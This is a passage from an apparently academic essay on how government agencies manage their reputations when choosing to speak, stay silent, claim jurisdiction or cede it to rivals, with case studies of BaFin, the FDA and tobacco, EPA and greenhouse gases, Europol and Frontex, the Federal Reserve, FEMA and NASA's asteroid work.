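The regulator tended to keep silent on issues where its reputation was strong or that fell outside its distinct jurisdiction. It tended to reply on issues within its core work where its reputation was weaker or still developing. An earlier conference version, Maor and Gilad's *Organisational Reputations and Communicative Dynamics*, also found that replies were most likely when the public was paying attention and the regulator could not easily turn the issue into a technical one.

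A similar study, *Regulatory agencies, reputational threats, and communicative responses* by Bach, Jugl and colleagues, found 4,312 articles mentioning Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* between 2002 and 2016. Of these, 710 contained a judgment of the agency, and BaFin responded in only 101 of them, or about 14%. The odds of a response were about six times as high when the judgment was negative as when it was positive.

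Most published opinions of BaFin's results and its compliance with rules were negative, while opinions of its expertise were fairly evenly split. The odds that BaFin responded were 1.9 times as high when an article judged its results, and 2.4 times as high when an article judged its compliance with rules. Judgments of its expertise or morals made no significant difference. BaFin therefore responded more on the subjects where it looked weak, much as the Israeli regulator had.

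In the German study, Bach and colleagues used the same articles to decide where BaFin's reputation was weak and to count its responses, so the two measures are not independent. They also counted only responses that appeared in the article itself, so BaFin would have looked silent if a journalist left out its statement or never asked for one. A response is also not always a defense, since BaFin was most likely to respond to opinions from its own present and former employees, apparently because it agreed with them.

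The regulators talked most where they were weak, which complicates the prediction that an agency draws attention to what it does well and stays away from what it does badly. This is probably because they were already responsible for these tasks. If a banking regulator ignores criticism of how it supervises banks, people will still hold it responsible for banks, and they will have heard only the critics' version. When critics attack something it is known to do well, it can safely ignore them. On an issue outside its jurisdiction, a reply might suggest that the issue was its responsibility.

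An agency's silence can therefore mean that it feels secure or that it wants to keep its distance. To tell which, we need to know whether its audiences already see the task as its job. Frequent public statements might come from a confident agency, but the Israeli and German results suggest that they often come from an insecure one. Rimkutė's research on the herbicide glyphosate, as described by Bach and colleagues, shows the same pattern. A regulator with a strong reputation said almost nothing when critics accused it of underestimating the health risks, while regulators with newer reputations publicly justified their assessments and emphasized their expertise.

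An agency may also keep quiet about the subjects it is best known for. Moschella and Pinto found that Federal Reserve governors changed what they discussed in speeches when the bank was more likely to have to reverse a policy. They talked less about inflation and economic activity, on which the bank's reputation rests, and more about newer subjects such as the regulation of risks to the whole financial system. A public reversal would presumably hurt the bank most on the subjects where people trust it most.

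Officials can also speak in technical language that tells most people little. According to King's College London's *Central bank shifts tone when reputation is threatened, study finds*, policymakers at the Bank of England used more technical language when the economy got worse, which the researchers call the "spoken equivalent of strategic silence". When the threat was instead a poor public view of the bank's performance, the policymakers talked more about people's lives and experiences.

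Maor explains that managers who want to keep a whole agency quiet have to centralize communication with outsiders, write guidelines on what staff may not discuss, and if necessary punish those who break them. Such guidelines would be good evidence that a silence was deliberate, but they wouldn't show that the agency was protecting its reputation, because politicians also pressure agencies to keep quiet.

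Replying to a critic or changing the subject of a speech takes an agency much less work than claiming jurisdiction. A press officer can answer an article in an afternoon, whereas an agency that claims jurisdiction over a new technology may have to supervise it for decades. A regulator that readily defends weak work it cannot drop might still refuse to take on more of it.

### Neglecting work that doesn't fit

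Every agency with several tasks has to put some before others, and it may overlook serious problems as a result. Gilad (2015), in *Political pressures, organizational identity, and attention to tasks*, explains these choices by the interaction between pressure from the public and politicians and the agency's organizational identity, meaning its members' shared sense of what kind of body it is. Gilad's examples come from financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. An agency readily attends to tasks that match its identity, but outside pressure is needed to keep other tasks on its agenda, and there is often little such pressure before a crisis.

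Britain's Financial Services Authority oversaw both how financial firms treated their customers and whether banks were sound. The Turner Review, which the authority's chairman published in 2009, concluded that with hindsight it had given too much weight to the treatment of customers. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, gave consumer protection too little weight. A 1994 law let it prohibit unfair mortgage lending, but it did not use that power broadly until July 2008, after the market had collapsed. Carpenter noticed that the Federal Reserve's governors suddenly began to talk about protecting consumers when politicians proposed a separate agency to do it. Congress created that agency anyway in 2010.

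The Federal Reserve had neglected a similar duty before. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 told bank regulators to encourage banks to lend in the poorer neighborhoods where they took deposits. *Broken Promises*, a conference paper on how the Federal Reserve carried out the act, argues that the law required the agency to deal with conflict, intimacy and justice. Its staff saw themselves as neutral, impersonal and efficient, so the task went against "everything they thought they were as an organization".

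Identity and reputation often lead to the same prediction, since an agency usually wants to be known for what it believes it is. The predictions differ when outsiders would reward work that insiders consider beneath them or foreign to the agency. An agency that cared only about its reputation would take up such work, while one guided by identity would neglect it. The Federal Reserve's record on mortgages seems to fit identity better, at least until the threat of a new agency became serious. But many of its leaders sincerely believed that markets needed little regulation, and that belief could have led to the same neglect whatever the agency's identity.

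Neglect is easier to see after a disaster than before it. If British banks had survived the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority's attention to customers might have looked like good judgment.

### The FDA and tobacco

For most of the twentieth century, the FDA maintained that it had no authority over cigarettes unless the seller made medical claims for them. In the 1950s it won court cases against two brands with such claims, one sold as preventing respiratory disease and the other as a weight-loss aid. In 1977 the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health petitioned the FDA to regulate all cigarettes as drugs. The agency refused, and a federal appeals court upheld its refusal in 1980 but said the agency could change its position.

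The law explains the denial well. A product counted as a drug if its maker intended it to affect the body, and tobacco companies said they were selling pleasure. There was also a practical reason. In 1972 FDA commissioner Charles Edwards told a Senate committee that if cigarettes were drugs they would have to come off the market, because nobody could prove them safe. An agency that banned a product used by tens of millions of adults would have faced a revolt, and one that approved it would have ruined its reputation as a protector of health. In the comparison above, *p* was close to zero. But since legal and reputational reasoning both favored denial, the denial can't show which mattered more.

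The FDA's change of position on cigarettes in the 1990s is more informative. In *Science and Politics at the FDA*, a 2010 interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter calls it a myth that the agency is "power hungry". He says its officials usually want authority when they think they can use it for public health, and that they debate at length which course of action would be credible. David Kessler, commissioner from 1990 to 1997, found a course that looked credible. In February 1994 he wrote to antismoking groups about accumulating evidence that manufacturers controlled nicotine levels to satisfy addiction. If they did, they intended cigarettes to affect the body, and cigarettes could meet the definition of a drug.

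The FDA's August 1996 rule classified cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, prohibited sales to anyone under 18 and restricted advertising that appealed to children, but it did not ban cigarettes. The agency aimed to halve young people's tobacco use within seven years. By focusing on children, Kessler replaced an impossible task with one at which the agency might visibly succeed.

The FDA's claim to jurisdiction over tobacco looks mostly like a claim made when its reputation was strong. The agency had been in disgrace in 1989, when investigators found that some of its employees had taken bribes from makers of generic drugs. Kessler rebuilt its reputation for enforcement, most famously by seizing orange juice that a large company had wrongly labeled "fresh". Maor's trigger, new information about harm, fits less well. People had known for thirty years that smoking killed, and the FDA's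 new evidence was about the companies' intentions and mainly strengthened its legal case.

Presidential policy mattered too, since Bill Clinton announced the proposed rule himself in August 1995. But Kessler's investigation was well under way by then. The agency's leaders evidently wanted the task before the White House adopted it, though they could hardly have completed the rule if Clinton had opposed them.

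In March 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. The majority reasoned that the FDA, having found cigarettes so dangerous, would have to ban them under the drug law, but Congress had passed six statutes since 1965 that assumed they would stay on sale. It also noted that Congress had passed those statutes while the FDA was repeatedly telling it that the agency had no jurisdiction. These denials helped defeat the FDA's later claim to jurisdiction. An agency that disclaims a task to avoid trouble may therefore be unable to claim it decades later.

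Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009, but the agency's leaders had not always wanted it. In October 2007, Commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach told a House subcommittee that the public might believe that products the agency approved were safe, and that people might smoke more as a result. He also warned that the work would conflict with the agency's mission of promoting health. This is rare evidence of an official stating a reputational fear before the outcome was known. It isn't decisive, because the George W. Bush administration also opposed the bill, and a commissioner could be expected to support the administration's position.

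The 2009 law dealt with several of these problems. It barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes, replaced the safety test with a standard of protecting public health, and made the industry pay for the work. It also prohibited companies from telling customers that the FDA had approved a tobacco product or considered it safe. An agency's reluctance to take on a task may therefore depend on the terms Congress offers.

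### EPA and greenhouse gases

EPA has changed its position on greenhouse gases more often, and the changes closely follow elections. In 1998, under Clinton, its general counsel concluded that the Clean Air Act gave it authority over carbon dioxide. The opinion was a response to a question from a hostile congressman. EPA had no plans to use the authority, and claiming it committed the agency to nothing. The following year, a group of private organizations tested the claim by petitioning EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles.

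By the time EPA answered, George W. Bush was President. He had promised during his campaign to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, but dropped the promise in March 2001, shortly after Christine Todd Whitman, his EPA administrator, publicly defended it. In 2003 the agency withdrew the 1998 opinion and rejected the petition. It argued that it had no authority, citing the tobacco decision to show that Congress would have spoken clearly on so important a subject. It added that regulating would be unwise even if it had the authority, partly because regulation would conflict with the President's preference for voluntary programs.

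Given the second argument, presidential policy best explains the denial. EPA might also have worried about being held responsible for a problem it could not solve alone, since most greenhouse gases come from other countries, but it had the same reason to worry in 1998, when it said it had the authority.

The Supreme Court ruled against EPA in April 2007 by five votes to four. It distinguished the case from tobacco, reasoning that authority over greenhouse gases would lead to regulation, whereas authority over cigarettes would have led to a ban. The Court required EPA to base any refusal to regulate on the statute, but did not order it to regulate. In the comparison above, this requirement in effect removed the option of staying out for policy reasons.

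The following months show most clearly what EPA's own officials wanted. In December 2007 they emailed the White House a draft finding that greenhouse gases endangered the public, and White House staff declined to open the email. In July 2008 the agency instead published a long request for comments, with a preface in which its administrator, Stephen Johnson, called the Clean Air Act ill-suited to regulating greenhouse gases. The request was a clear hedge because it let EPA respond to the Court without deciding anything. The unopened draft suggests that the White House chose the hedge. The officials who wrote the draft may have been protecting EPA's scientific reputation, or they may simply have been doing what the Court had told them to do.

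EPA issued its endangerment finding under Barack Obama in 2009 and withdrew it under Donald Trump in 2026, returning to roughly the position the agency had taken in 2003. Presidential policy again explains the direction of both changes but does not fully explain their timing. During Trump's first term, EPA weakened the vehicle standards but left the finding in place. Between his two terms, the Supreme Court announced the major questions doctrine and ended Chevron deference, which gave EPA's lawyers better arguments for a narrow reading of the act. Concern for reputation might have made EPA hesitate to contradict its own scientists during the first term, but the legal risk alone would have been enough reason to keep the finding.

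## Unique reputation and rival agencies

An agency deciding whether to claim a task also has to consider who else might do it. If several bodies could do the work equally well, politicians lose little by ignoring any one of them. Agencies therefore value a unique reputation, the belief that an agency does something no other body can do as well. Pinchot's foresters had such a reputation in 1905, and it helped them take control of the forests from the Interior Department.

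A rival can destroy the belief that only one agency can do a job well, even if that agency's own work gets no worse. If a second agency began reviewing drugs as quickly and safely as the FDA, Congress could threaten to give it the FDA's work. An agency may therefore resist a rival's entry even when it has more work than it can handle.

Concern for its unique reputation can keep an agency out of a rival's field. Audiences there will compare the newcomer with an agency that has done the work for years, and the newcomer will probably look worse. The newcomer may also provoke a fight with the established agency and neglect the work it is known for.

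Defending a unique reputation is different from defending a budget or staff, although agencies often do both. An agency that cares mainly about money should object to losing any funded program and welcome any new one, while one that cares about being unique should object when a rival starts doing the same work, even if its own budget stays the same. It might also give up a well-funded program that doesn't fit its reputation, as the Agriculture Department tried to do with food stamps.

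### Police forces and border guards

In *Friend or Foe?*, Busuioc asked why national authorities worked willingly with one European Union agency and held back from another. Europol, which began with a 1995 convention, collects information about serious crime from national police forces and analyzes it. Frontex, which dates from 2004, coordinates operations at the EU's external borders. Both depend on national authorities, cannot compel them to help, and work in areas that governments guard closely, so one would expect them to have similar trouble getting cooperation.

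Busuioc used legal and policy documents, earlier research and 21 interviews with officials who worked in or with the two agencies. The interviewees included five current or former directors and deputy directors.

National police forces shared little with Europol. A House of Lords report cited by Busuioc found that up to 80% of the information exchanged by countries' liaison officers bypassed the formal systems. Police build their reputations by solving cases at home. One interviewee said the hero in law enforcement is "the guy who solves the case", so an officer who gives Europol a list of names and telephone numbers may later see Europol take the credit. Others said investigators worried that Europol would find leads in other countries and make a simple case too difficult to close.

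Europol tried to win over national police forces by publicizing its successes. Busuioc thinks this may have backfired, because each success suggested that the national force had not solved the case alone.

Border guards had more to gain from cooperating. Many EU countries had abolished checks at the borders between them, so people who entered through Greece could later claim asylum in Germany or Sweden. A border authority therefore looked more competent when other countries' authorities did their jobs well. Frontex also left the host country in charge of each operation, and the guards who came to help belonged to other national services. The host authority did not object to them working on its territory. Busuioc concludes that authorities resist a body because it could take credit for their work, not merely because its work overlaps with theirs.

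The police evidence separates reputation from money fairly well, because Europol had its own budget and did not take over national forces' funds or staff. The Frontex evidence separates them less well, because host countries also received money and equipment. Police also have an ordinary reason for secrecy, which is to protect undercover operations. Much of the testimony about national forces' motives comes from Europol's own staff, who might rather blame rivalry than admit that Europol was not very useful.

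Busuioc's explanation predicts that national authorities will cooperate less with Frontex if it competes with them for credit. When she wrote, the EU was considering giving Frontex its own border guards, who could create such competition. National officials were already objecting, and one warned that "the problem of Europol can become the problem of Frontex". The EU agreed in 2019 to give Frontex its own uniformed officers, so researchers can now test the prediction.

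### Cooperating to protect turf

In *Managing European risks without a European State*, Heims (2014) found it puzzling that national regulators often support EU bodies that could become their rivals. Part of the reason seems to be that an agency can use one partner to strengthen itself against a third party.

*Regulatory co-ordination in the EU* (Heims 2017) compares food and maritime safety authorities in Britain and Germany, using documents and interviews with British, German and EU officials. The food authorities liked EU coordination because it strengthened their position over lower-level authorities. The maritime authorities opposed it because they thought the EU threatened their established position in the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping. Authorities in the same field reacted the same way in both countries, so a difference between British and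 German attitudes to the EU cannot explain the result.

In a 2019 article on why agencies sometimes cooperate, Heims argued that protecting turf can make cooperation possible, because an agency whose turf is secure has less to fear from a partner. This agrees with what Busuioc found among border guards, but it also makes the theory easier to fit to any result. If a regulator rejects a partner, a researcher can say it was defending its turf against that partner, and if it welcomes the partner, the researcher can usually find a third body it wanted to outdo. To test the argument, a researcher would have to establish which body the regulator saw as its main rival before anyone proposed cooperation.

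Other research suggests that bodies with similar jobs often cooperate. *European Administrative Networks, Private Networks and Agencies* (2022), which compares banking and electricity regulation, supports earlier findings that European bodies do so when they have complementary resources and overlapping missions. These findings are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, in which overlap turns agencies into rivals. They fit Busuioc's version better, provided that each body keeps the credit for its own part of the work.

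### Rivalry inside the European Commission

Departments of a single organization can also compete. The European Commission, the EU's executive, divides its work among departments called directorates-general, which have to cooperate when they prepare policies. *Inside the EU Commission*, by Finke and Blom-Hansen, draws on reputational theory to explain how much they cooperate. It uses records of about 28,000 initiatives from 2012 to 2015, taken from the Commission's internal coordination system, and relates coordination to each initiative's salience and to the Commission's vulnerability to outside institutions. If officials want to protect the reputation of the Commission as a whole, they should coordinate more carefully when outsiders are watching.

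A department may instead join in to stop a rival from shaping a policy alone. Finke (2020), in *Turf wars in government administration*, tested this idea against the possibility that departments want better policy. Departments that want better policy would contribute where their help is useful, while those competing for turf would waste effort. Finke checked these predictions against policy proposals that the Commission had adopted and published.

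Even clear signs of wasted effort would be better evidence that departments compete for turf than that they care about their reputations, because a department might want influence over a policy even if no outsider ever learned which department had shaped it. The motives probably also vary from case to case. *External pressure, bureaucratic politics and policy insiders* (2025) found that different combinations of outside pressure, bureaucratic politics and insiders' influence could lead to substantial change when Commission departments consulted each other.

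### The Federal Reserve and the consumer agency

An agency can respond to a potential rival before that rival exists. On March 5, 2009, members of Congress announced a bill to create an independent regulator for consumer financial products. *Demonstrative Consumer Regulation by the Federal Reserve* (Carpenter 2010) compares the central bank's public behavior before and after that date.

The Federal Reserve had been fairly inactive on consumer protection while home foreclosures soared in 2006 and 2007. Two weeks after the announcement, Fed governor Daniel Tarullo gave the bank's first comprehensive public statement on consumer protection since the financial crash of September 2008. Chairman Ben Bernanke gave a major speech on the subject in April. In July, the Fed proposed stricter mortgage disclosure rules on the same day Tarullo warned the Senate about moving the bank's consumer powers to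 another agency.

The bank also announced more enforcement actions against banks and lenders. The monthly average rose from just over three in 2007 to about eight and a half in the six months after the crash, and to about sixteen in the six months after the bill. Enforcement cases take time to prepare, so these averages can't show how much of the last increase was a delayed response to the crash.

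Carpenter used statistical models to separate the effects of the two events. When he treated both as permanent changes, the crash was associated with about 5.5 extra announcements a month and the bill with about 2.3. When he treated them as six-month boosts and allowed for the previous month's total, the crash figure fell to between 1.2 and 1.5, which could easily be chance. The bill figure rose to around 3. He concludes that the bank was mostly responding to the threat of a new agency. That conclusion depends heavily on the six-month version, and it is hard to see why the worst financial crisis in decades would affect a regulator for only six months.

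The speeches are more persuasive evidence because they shifted to consumer protection when the bank was about to face a rival on that subject. However, another governor had discussed consumer protection in 2007 and 2008, though often while defending subprime lending (loans to people with poor credit).

The bill threatened the bank's money and staff as well as its reputation, so we cannot tell from this case which of these the bank was defending. The Federal Trade Commission, which also had consumer protection duties in finance, reacted similarly. William Kovacic, one of its commissioners, objected to losing this work and suggested that Congress widen the commission's powers instead.

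Carpenter predicted that the Federal Reserve would abandon its new approach if Congress dropped the bill. Dropping it would have been a good test of whether the threat was driving the new approach, but Congress passed a reform law in July 2010. The law moved the Federal Reserve's consumer protection powers to a new bureau that sits inside the Federal Reserve and draws on its earnings, but makes its own rules.

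The Federal Reserve's poor record on mortgages helps explain why Congress took these powers from its governors. It explains less well why Congress put the bureau inside the Federal Reserve, a placement that was part of a compromise between Democrats and moderate Republicans. In *Institutional Strangulation*, Carpenter (2010) argues more broadly that turf and reputation were perhaps the most important of several forces that weakened financial reform. The others included congressional committees, partisan obstruction and the professional culture of finance. Agencies' reputations therefore seem to have influenced the fight over the new powers but did not settle it.

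### When nobody owns the whole problem

Before the reform, several agencies shared responsibility for protecting borrowers, and none was accountable for the whole problem. In 2003, the law professor William Buzbee offered an explanation for such gaps that does not depend on unique reputations. He argued that a problem spanning many regulators' jurisdictions can become a "regulatory commons".

The term "regulatory commons" comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture put too many animals on it because each keeps the profit from an extra animal while all share the damage. In a regulatory commons, regulators do too little, because whichever one takes on the problem uses its own resources and faces the political trouble, while the others share the benefits. Citizens also don't know whom to petition or blame. One of Buzbee's examples is urban sprawl. Towns, states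 and federal agencies all make decisions that affect it, but none is in charge of it.

Sharing the blame can greatly weaken an agency's reason to act. In the earlier numerical comparison of claiming and declining a task, when a scandal put 50 units of blame on an agency for standing by, the agency needed only about a 17% chance of success to claim the task. If five agencies shared that blame equally, each would face only 10 units, and the minimum would return to about 57%. A weak agency would again stay out, even though the public would be just as angry.

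Buzbee argues that even a capable and admired agency may neglect a problem because other agencies could deal with it too. In the reputational explanation, an agency holds back because it expects to look incompetent or because the task falls outside what it is known for. Both explanations predict neglect when several agencies share a problem that none of them is good at, so neglect in such cases is not evidence for one over the other.

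How other agencies respond when one takes up the shared problem would help distinguish the two explanations. If they had been leaving the problem to each other, they should now do even less. If they care about unique reputations, those that see the problem as part of their own field should hurry to claim it, much as Maor expects when a rival regulator moves in. The Federal Reserve's behavior in 2009 fits the second prediction better, although the rival agency had only been proposed and the Fed's budget was also at stake.

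Another test is to give one agency sole responsibility for a problem. Buzbee's argument implies that the agency should start working on it, because it can no longer leave the work or the blame to others. A reputational theory implies that the agency may still try to give up the responsibility if it expects to fail. The Interstate Commerce Commission had sole responsibility for the national railroad plan and asked Congress three times to relieve it of the task, so shared responsibility cannot explain its reluctance.

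Mortgage lending before the crisis is an imperfect example of a regulatory commons. Many agencies supervised lenders, but the 1994 law gave the Federal Reserve the power to prohibit unfair mortgage lending across the whole industry, so it could have acted alone. The division of responsibility may still have protected it from blame, because few borrowers would have known it had this power. One could test this by comparing how often newspapers and congressional hearings before 2008 named the Federal Reserve, other regulators, or no regulator at all. Buzbee's explanation would become more plausible if they rarely singled out any regulator. If they often named the Federal Reserve and it still did little, its view of its own mission would be a better explanation.

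## Preventing disasters: earning a reputation when success cannot be seen

Preventing rare disasters is a poor way for an agency to earn a performative reputation, because it usually has no visible results to show people, as an agency that delivers mail or reviews drugs does. A year without a disaster is weak evidence of success, since in most years none would have happened even if the agency had done no work. But everybody finds out when it fails.

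People can doubt that prevention was necessary long after the danger has passed. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent heavily to repair computers that might misread the year 2000. Few computers failed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated.

### How little a quiet decade shows

Suppose that a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year if nobody does anything about it. A good agency halves the risk to 1 in 200, and a useless one leaves it unchanged. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agency this is gives it a 50% chance of being good. Ten years then pass without a disaster. The chance of that is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95.1%, under a good agency and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, under a useless one. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the probability that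 the agency is good is now

0.951 / (0.951 + 0.904) ≈ 51.3%.

After ten years without a disaster, the observer's confidence in the agency has risen by little more than one percentage point. Even if a good agency eliminated the risk entirely, that confidence would reach only 52.5%. The observer would need about 584 years without a disaster to become 95% sure that the agency halves the risk.

A single disaster is much more informative than a year without one. It is twice as likely under a useless agency as under a good one, so it would lower the observer's confidence that the agency is good from 50% to about 33%. Returning to 50% would then take about 138 years without a disaster. Yet even a good agency has about a 5% chance of a disaster in any decade through bad luck.

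An agency that cares about its reputation therefore has good reason to avoid this kind of work. In the earlier numerical comparison, an agency needs about a 57% chance of success for claiming a task to be better than declining it. If the agency gets no credit for success, the chance it needs rises to 85%.

The problem is less severe when disasters are common. In *Private Choices, Public Harms*, the political scientist Patrick Roberts calls measuring prevention "accounting for non-events". He cites a study estimating that each dollar the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) spent on reducing hazards would bring about four dollars in future benefits. Researchers can make such estimates because floods and earthquakes strike many towns, some better prepared than others, but they cannot do this for a catastrophe that would happen once and affect everyone.

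### What audiences judge instead

When an agency has no record of results, audiences can look at its technical reputation, since they can check its staff's training and published methods in any year. But an agency may understand a danger well and still be unable to stop it. For example, seismologists can map a fault in detail but can't prevent an earthquake.

Outside experts can vouch for an agency, but they often have close ties to it. In the 1990s, state emergency managers praised FEMA, which coordinates federal help after disasters. One said of its staff, "They think like we do." Few people knew the work better, but FEMA also gave their states grants, and people who share an agency's assumptions are unlikely to notice when those assumptions are wrong.

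Drills test how agencies respond to disasters that rarely happen. In 2004, officials from 50 organizations spent five days on Hurricane Pam, an exercise about a fictional category 4 storm hitting New Orleans. The scenario closely resembled Hurricane Katrina, which struck a year later. But according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, officials cut the exercise's funding before anybody had worked through a failure of communications, and the plan left many issues "to be determined". Walter Maestri, the emergency manager of a neighboring parish, recalled that federal officials had confidently told everyone what each would do, and "the locals accepted that". The drill apparently made people more confident without making them much better prepared. Drills also cover only the problems their designers think of.

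Frequent small disasters give audiences a record to judge, but success in small disasters may not carry over to large ones. FEMA performed ably when a series of hurricanes hit Florida in 2004, and Kamarck (2013) notes that criticism of its director, Michael Brown, is hard to find before Katrina. In an ordinary storm, local police and firefighters respond first and FEMA supports them. When Hurricane Andrew devastated south Florida in 1992, the local responders were victims themselves, and nobody could assess the damage. However many small storms FEMA had handled well, people could have learned little from them about how it would cope with a disaster like Andrew.

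People see disaster response on television, so an agency can also become known for that instead of for prevention. A quick response saves lives, but generous help afterward can leave people in as much danger as before. In 1979 Hurricane Frederic flattened 140 homes on Dauphin Island, Alabama. Five more hurricanes struck the island by the end of 2005, and residents rebuilt after each one. The Hoover Institution essay describes Gulf Coast communities like this one using federal relief money to grow.

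### FEMA's turn from nuclear war to hurricanes

FEMA's predecessors mostly prepared for nuclear war. A 1948 report proposed a civil defense organization that would also help in natural disasters, but the idea was soon set aside after the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the start of the Korean War. The Federal Civil Defense Administration sent households almost 400 million pieces of literature. No attack came to test its advice, and the public gradually lost faith in civil defense once Soviet missiles could arrive within minutes. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts 2004) argues that agencies with so little reputation were at the mercy of politicians' changing priorities.

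President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 by combining more than a hundred programs, including civil defense, disaster relief and fire prevention. Louis Giuffrida, Ronald Reagan's first director, wanted the agency to lead the response to terrorism too. FEMA developed a secret plan to take control of the country under martial law during a national crisis. In 1984 the attorney general objected to making FEMA an "emergency czar", and Giuffrida resigned the following year during a fraud investigation. FEMA had claimed a task without the budget, expertise or political influence to carry it out, and stronger agencies pushed it back.

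FEMA did little better with large natural disasters. After Hurricane Andrew, its hurricane team bought walkie-talkies from Radio Shack because the agency's national security division controlled the satellite phones. Three days after the storm, Dade County's emergency director asked at a press conference, "Where the hell is the cavalry on this one?" President George H. W. Bush sent nearly 20,000 troops and put his transportation secretary in charge. Some members of Congress wanted to abolish FEMA.

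James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in an Arkansas county, became FEMA's director in 1993 and asked one of those members to give him a year to fix the agency. He adopted an "all hazards" approach, which gives priority to plans and equipment that are useful in any kind of disaster. In practice this favored natural disasters, because they were the most frequent. Until then, about 38% of FEMA's staff had worked on national security. Witt abolished the national security directorate, reassigned more than a hundred of its people, and began sending supplies before a storm made landfall. In 1994 Congress repealed the 1950 civil defense law, and nearly $200 million moved to natural disasters and all-hazards work.

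Roberts measured the change in FEMA's reputation by counting editorials in major newspapers. Almost all were negative before the reforms, but from 1995 to 2002 all were positive or neutral. Some of this praise probably reflected generous aid more than skill. Presidents declared an average of 1.3 major disasters a month between 1953 and 1969, and 3.9 a month between 1989 and 2005. The economists Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel found that in the 1990s, states politically important to the President had higher rates of disaster declarations.

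The new reputation helped Witt refuse work. White House security officials wanted FEMA to do more about terrorism, but the agency declined an offer to train local emergency crews for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The Defense and Justice departments ran the training instead. A former civil defense official told Roberts that he had twice asked Witt to take on such programs, and that Witt refused because he thought FEMA lacked the resources to run them adequately. Witt, however, said he had asked the attorney general to move the Justice Department's training office to FEMA, and she had refused.

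If the official's account is right, Witt turned down a funded task because he expected to do it badly, which a theory of budget-seeking agencies cannot easily explain. Roberts adds that FEMA had no intelligence or police powers, so if it had accepted responsibility for preventing attacks, people could have blamed it for attacks it could not stop. Terrorism also offered few chances to succeed in public. By Witt's count, only two of the more than 500 emergencies and major disasters FEMA responded to in the 1990s involved terrorism.

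### What happened to FEMA's autonomy

Joe Allbaugh, whom George W. Bush appointed director of FEMA in 2001, wanted the agency to return to civil defense and counterterrorism even before the attacks of September 11. He ended Project Impact, which gave communities grants to make themselves more resistant to disasters. Almost immediately, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake shook Seattle, one of the program's model communities. The mayor said on national television that Project Impact was the reason the city had suffered almost no damage, and Congress restored the money. Few prevention programs get such a well-timed demonstration, and even this one proved little, because an earthquake closer to the city could have devastated it anyway.

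In March 2003, FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. Writing in 2004, Roberts thought that FEMA's reputation had largely protected its mission. Political appointees had ordered a new national response plan that strongly emphasized terrorism, but after state and local officials objected, the planners cut the draft from 53 pages to 11 and returned to the all-hazards approach. Roberts also worried because FEMA's director no longer reported directly to the President and much of the new money for emergency management could be used only against terrorism.

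The agency was also losing people. By 2005 it had about 2,500 full-time employees, and 15% to 20% of its posts were vacant. In July the department's secretary announced another reorganization that included FEMA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization*. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29 and killed more than a thousand people. Federal help was late and disorganized, and FEMA's reputation collapsed.

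People disagree about what went wrong at FEMA. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Using Organizations*, argues that FEMA's ability to provide disaster relief decayed when the Bush administration shifted its focus to terrorism. Part of the Senate's 2006 report, *Hurricane Katrina*, blames FEMA's loss of independence, since its director now had to clear his budget with an undersecretary and the secretary before the President saw it. However, the Hoover Institution essay notes that grants for emergency preparedness and natural disasters had increased slightly since 2001. An analysis published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found no evidence that FEMA had recently performed substantially better as an independent agency.

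This dispute is hard to settle because no catastrophic disaster struck during Witt's eight years, so FEMA's readiness for one could not be observed. Roberts thinks Witt was very lucky in this. The Hoover Institution essay judges that FEMA was far better prepared for a catastrophe under Witt than in 2005, which is plausible given the vacancies.

In a 2006 article, Roberts concluded that reputation is a limited basis for autonomy. His earlier paper suggests why. Pinchot and Wiley had built coalitions that could resist politicians, whereas Witt won support by helping politicians take credit for disaster relief. That support was worth less once a new President had other priorities. FEMA is still exposed to such changes. Governing reports that early in 2025 Donald Trump said he was considering "getting rid" of it and leaving disasters to the states.

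Carpenter and Krause can respond that reputations consist of beliefs that audiences are free to revise, so the theory never implied that autonomy would last. FEMA's history would then support the theory, because the agency kept its autonomy only as long as people admired it. But the order of events doesn't quite fit, because editorials were still favorable in 2002, when Congress voted to put FEMA in the new department, and its reputation didn't collapse until three years later. A better response is that audiences admired FEMA for handling hurricanes, which gave it little protection once politicians cared mainly about terrorism.

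### NASA and asteroids

Planetary defense, the work of finding and deflecting asteroids and comets that might hit Earth, gives an agency even less of a record. An asteroid a kilometer wide, large enough to cause worldwide damage, strikes about once every half a million years, and nobody has ever had to stop one.

NASA, the US space agency, did not seek the task of finding dangerous asteroids. In 1990 Congress told it to study how to detect them. The resulting 1992 report proposed an international network of telescopes, but NASA did not build it. Astronomers in the field complained that people found the subject hard to take seriously, a problem they called the "giggle factor". The subject became harder to dismiss in July 1994, when fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. The House science committee asked NASA for a plan, and in 1998 the agency committed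 to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide within ten years. It reached the goal slightly late, around 2010.

Congress set a much harder target in 2005, when it told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide by the end of 2020. The same law added the work to the agency's charter and referred to NASA's "unique competence", so Congress evidently believed no other body could do it as well. NASA replied in 2007 that it could not afford to start a new program, and by the deadline it had found fewer than half of the objects. In 2008, a decade after NASA had agreed to search for asteroids, it was still unclear which agency would be responsible for deflecting one on course for the Earth, and Congress told the White House science office to recommend an agency.

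In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 meters wide exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring more than a thousand people, mostly through broken glass. NASA's inspector general reported the next year that a single executive was managing a loose collection of asteroid projects with too little oversight. In January 2016 NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office to oversee the search for dangerous asteroids, issue warnings and help plan the government's response to a threat.

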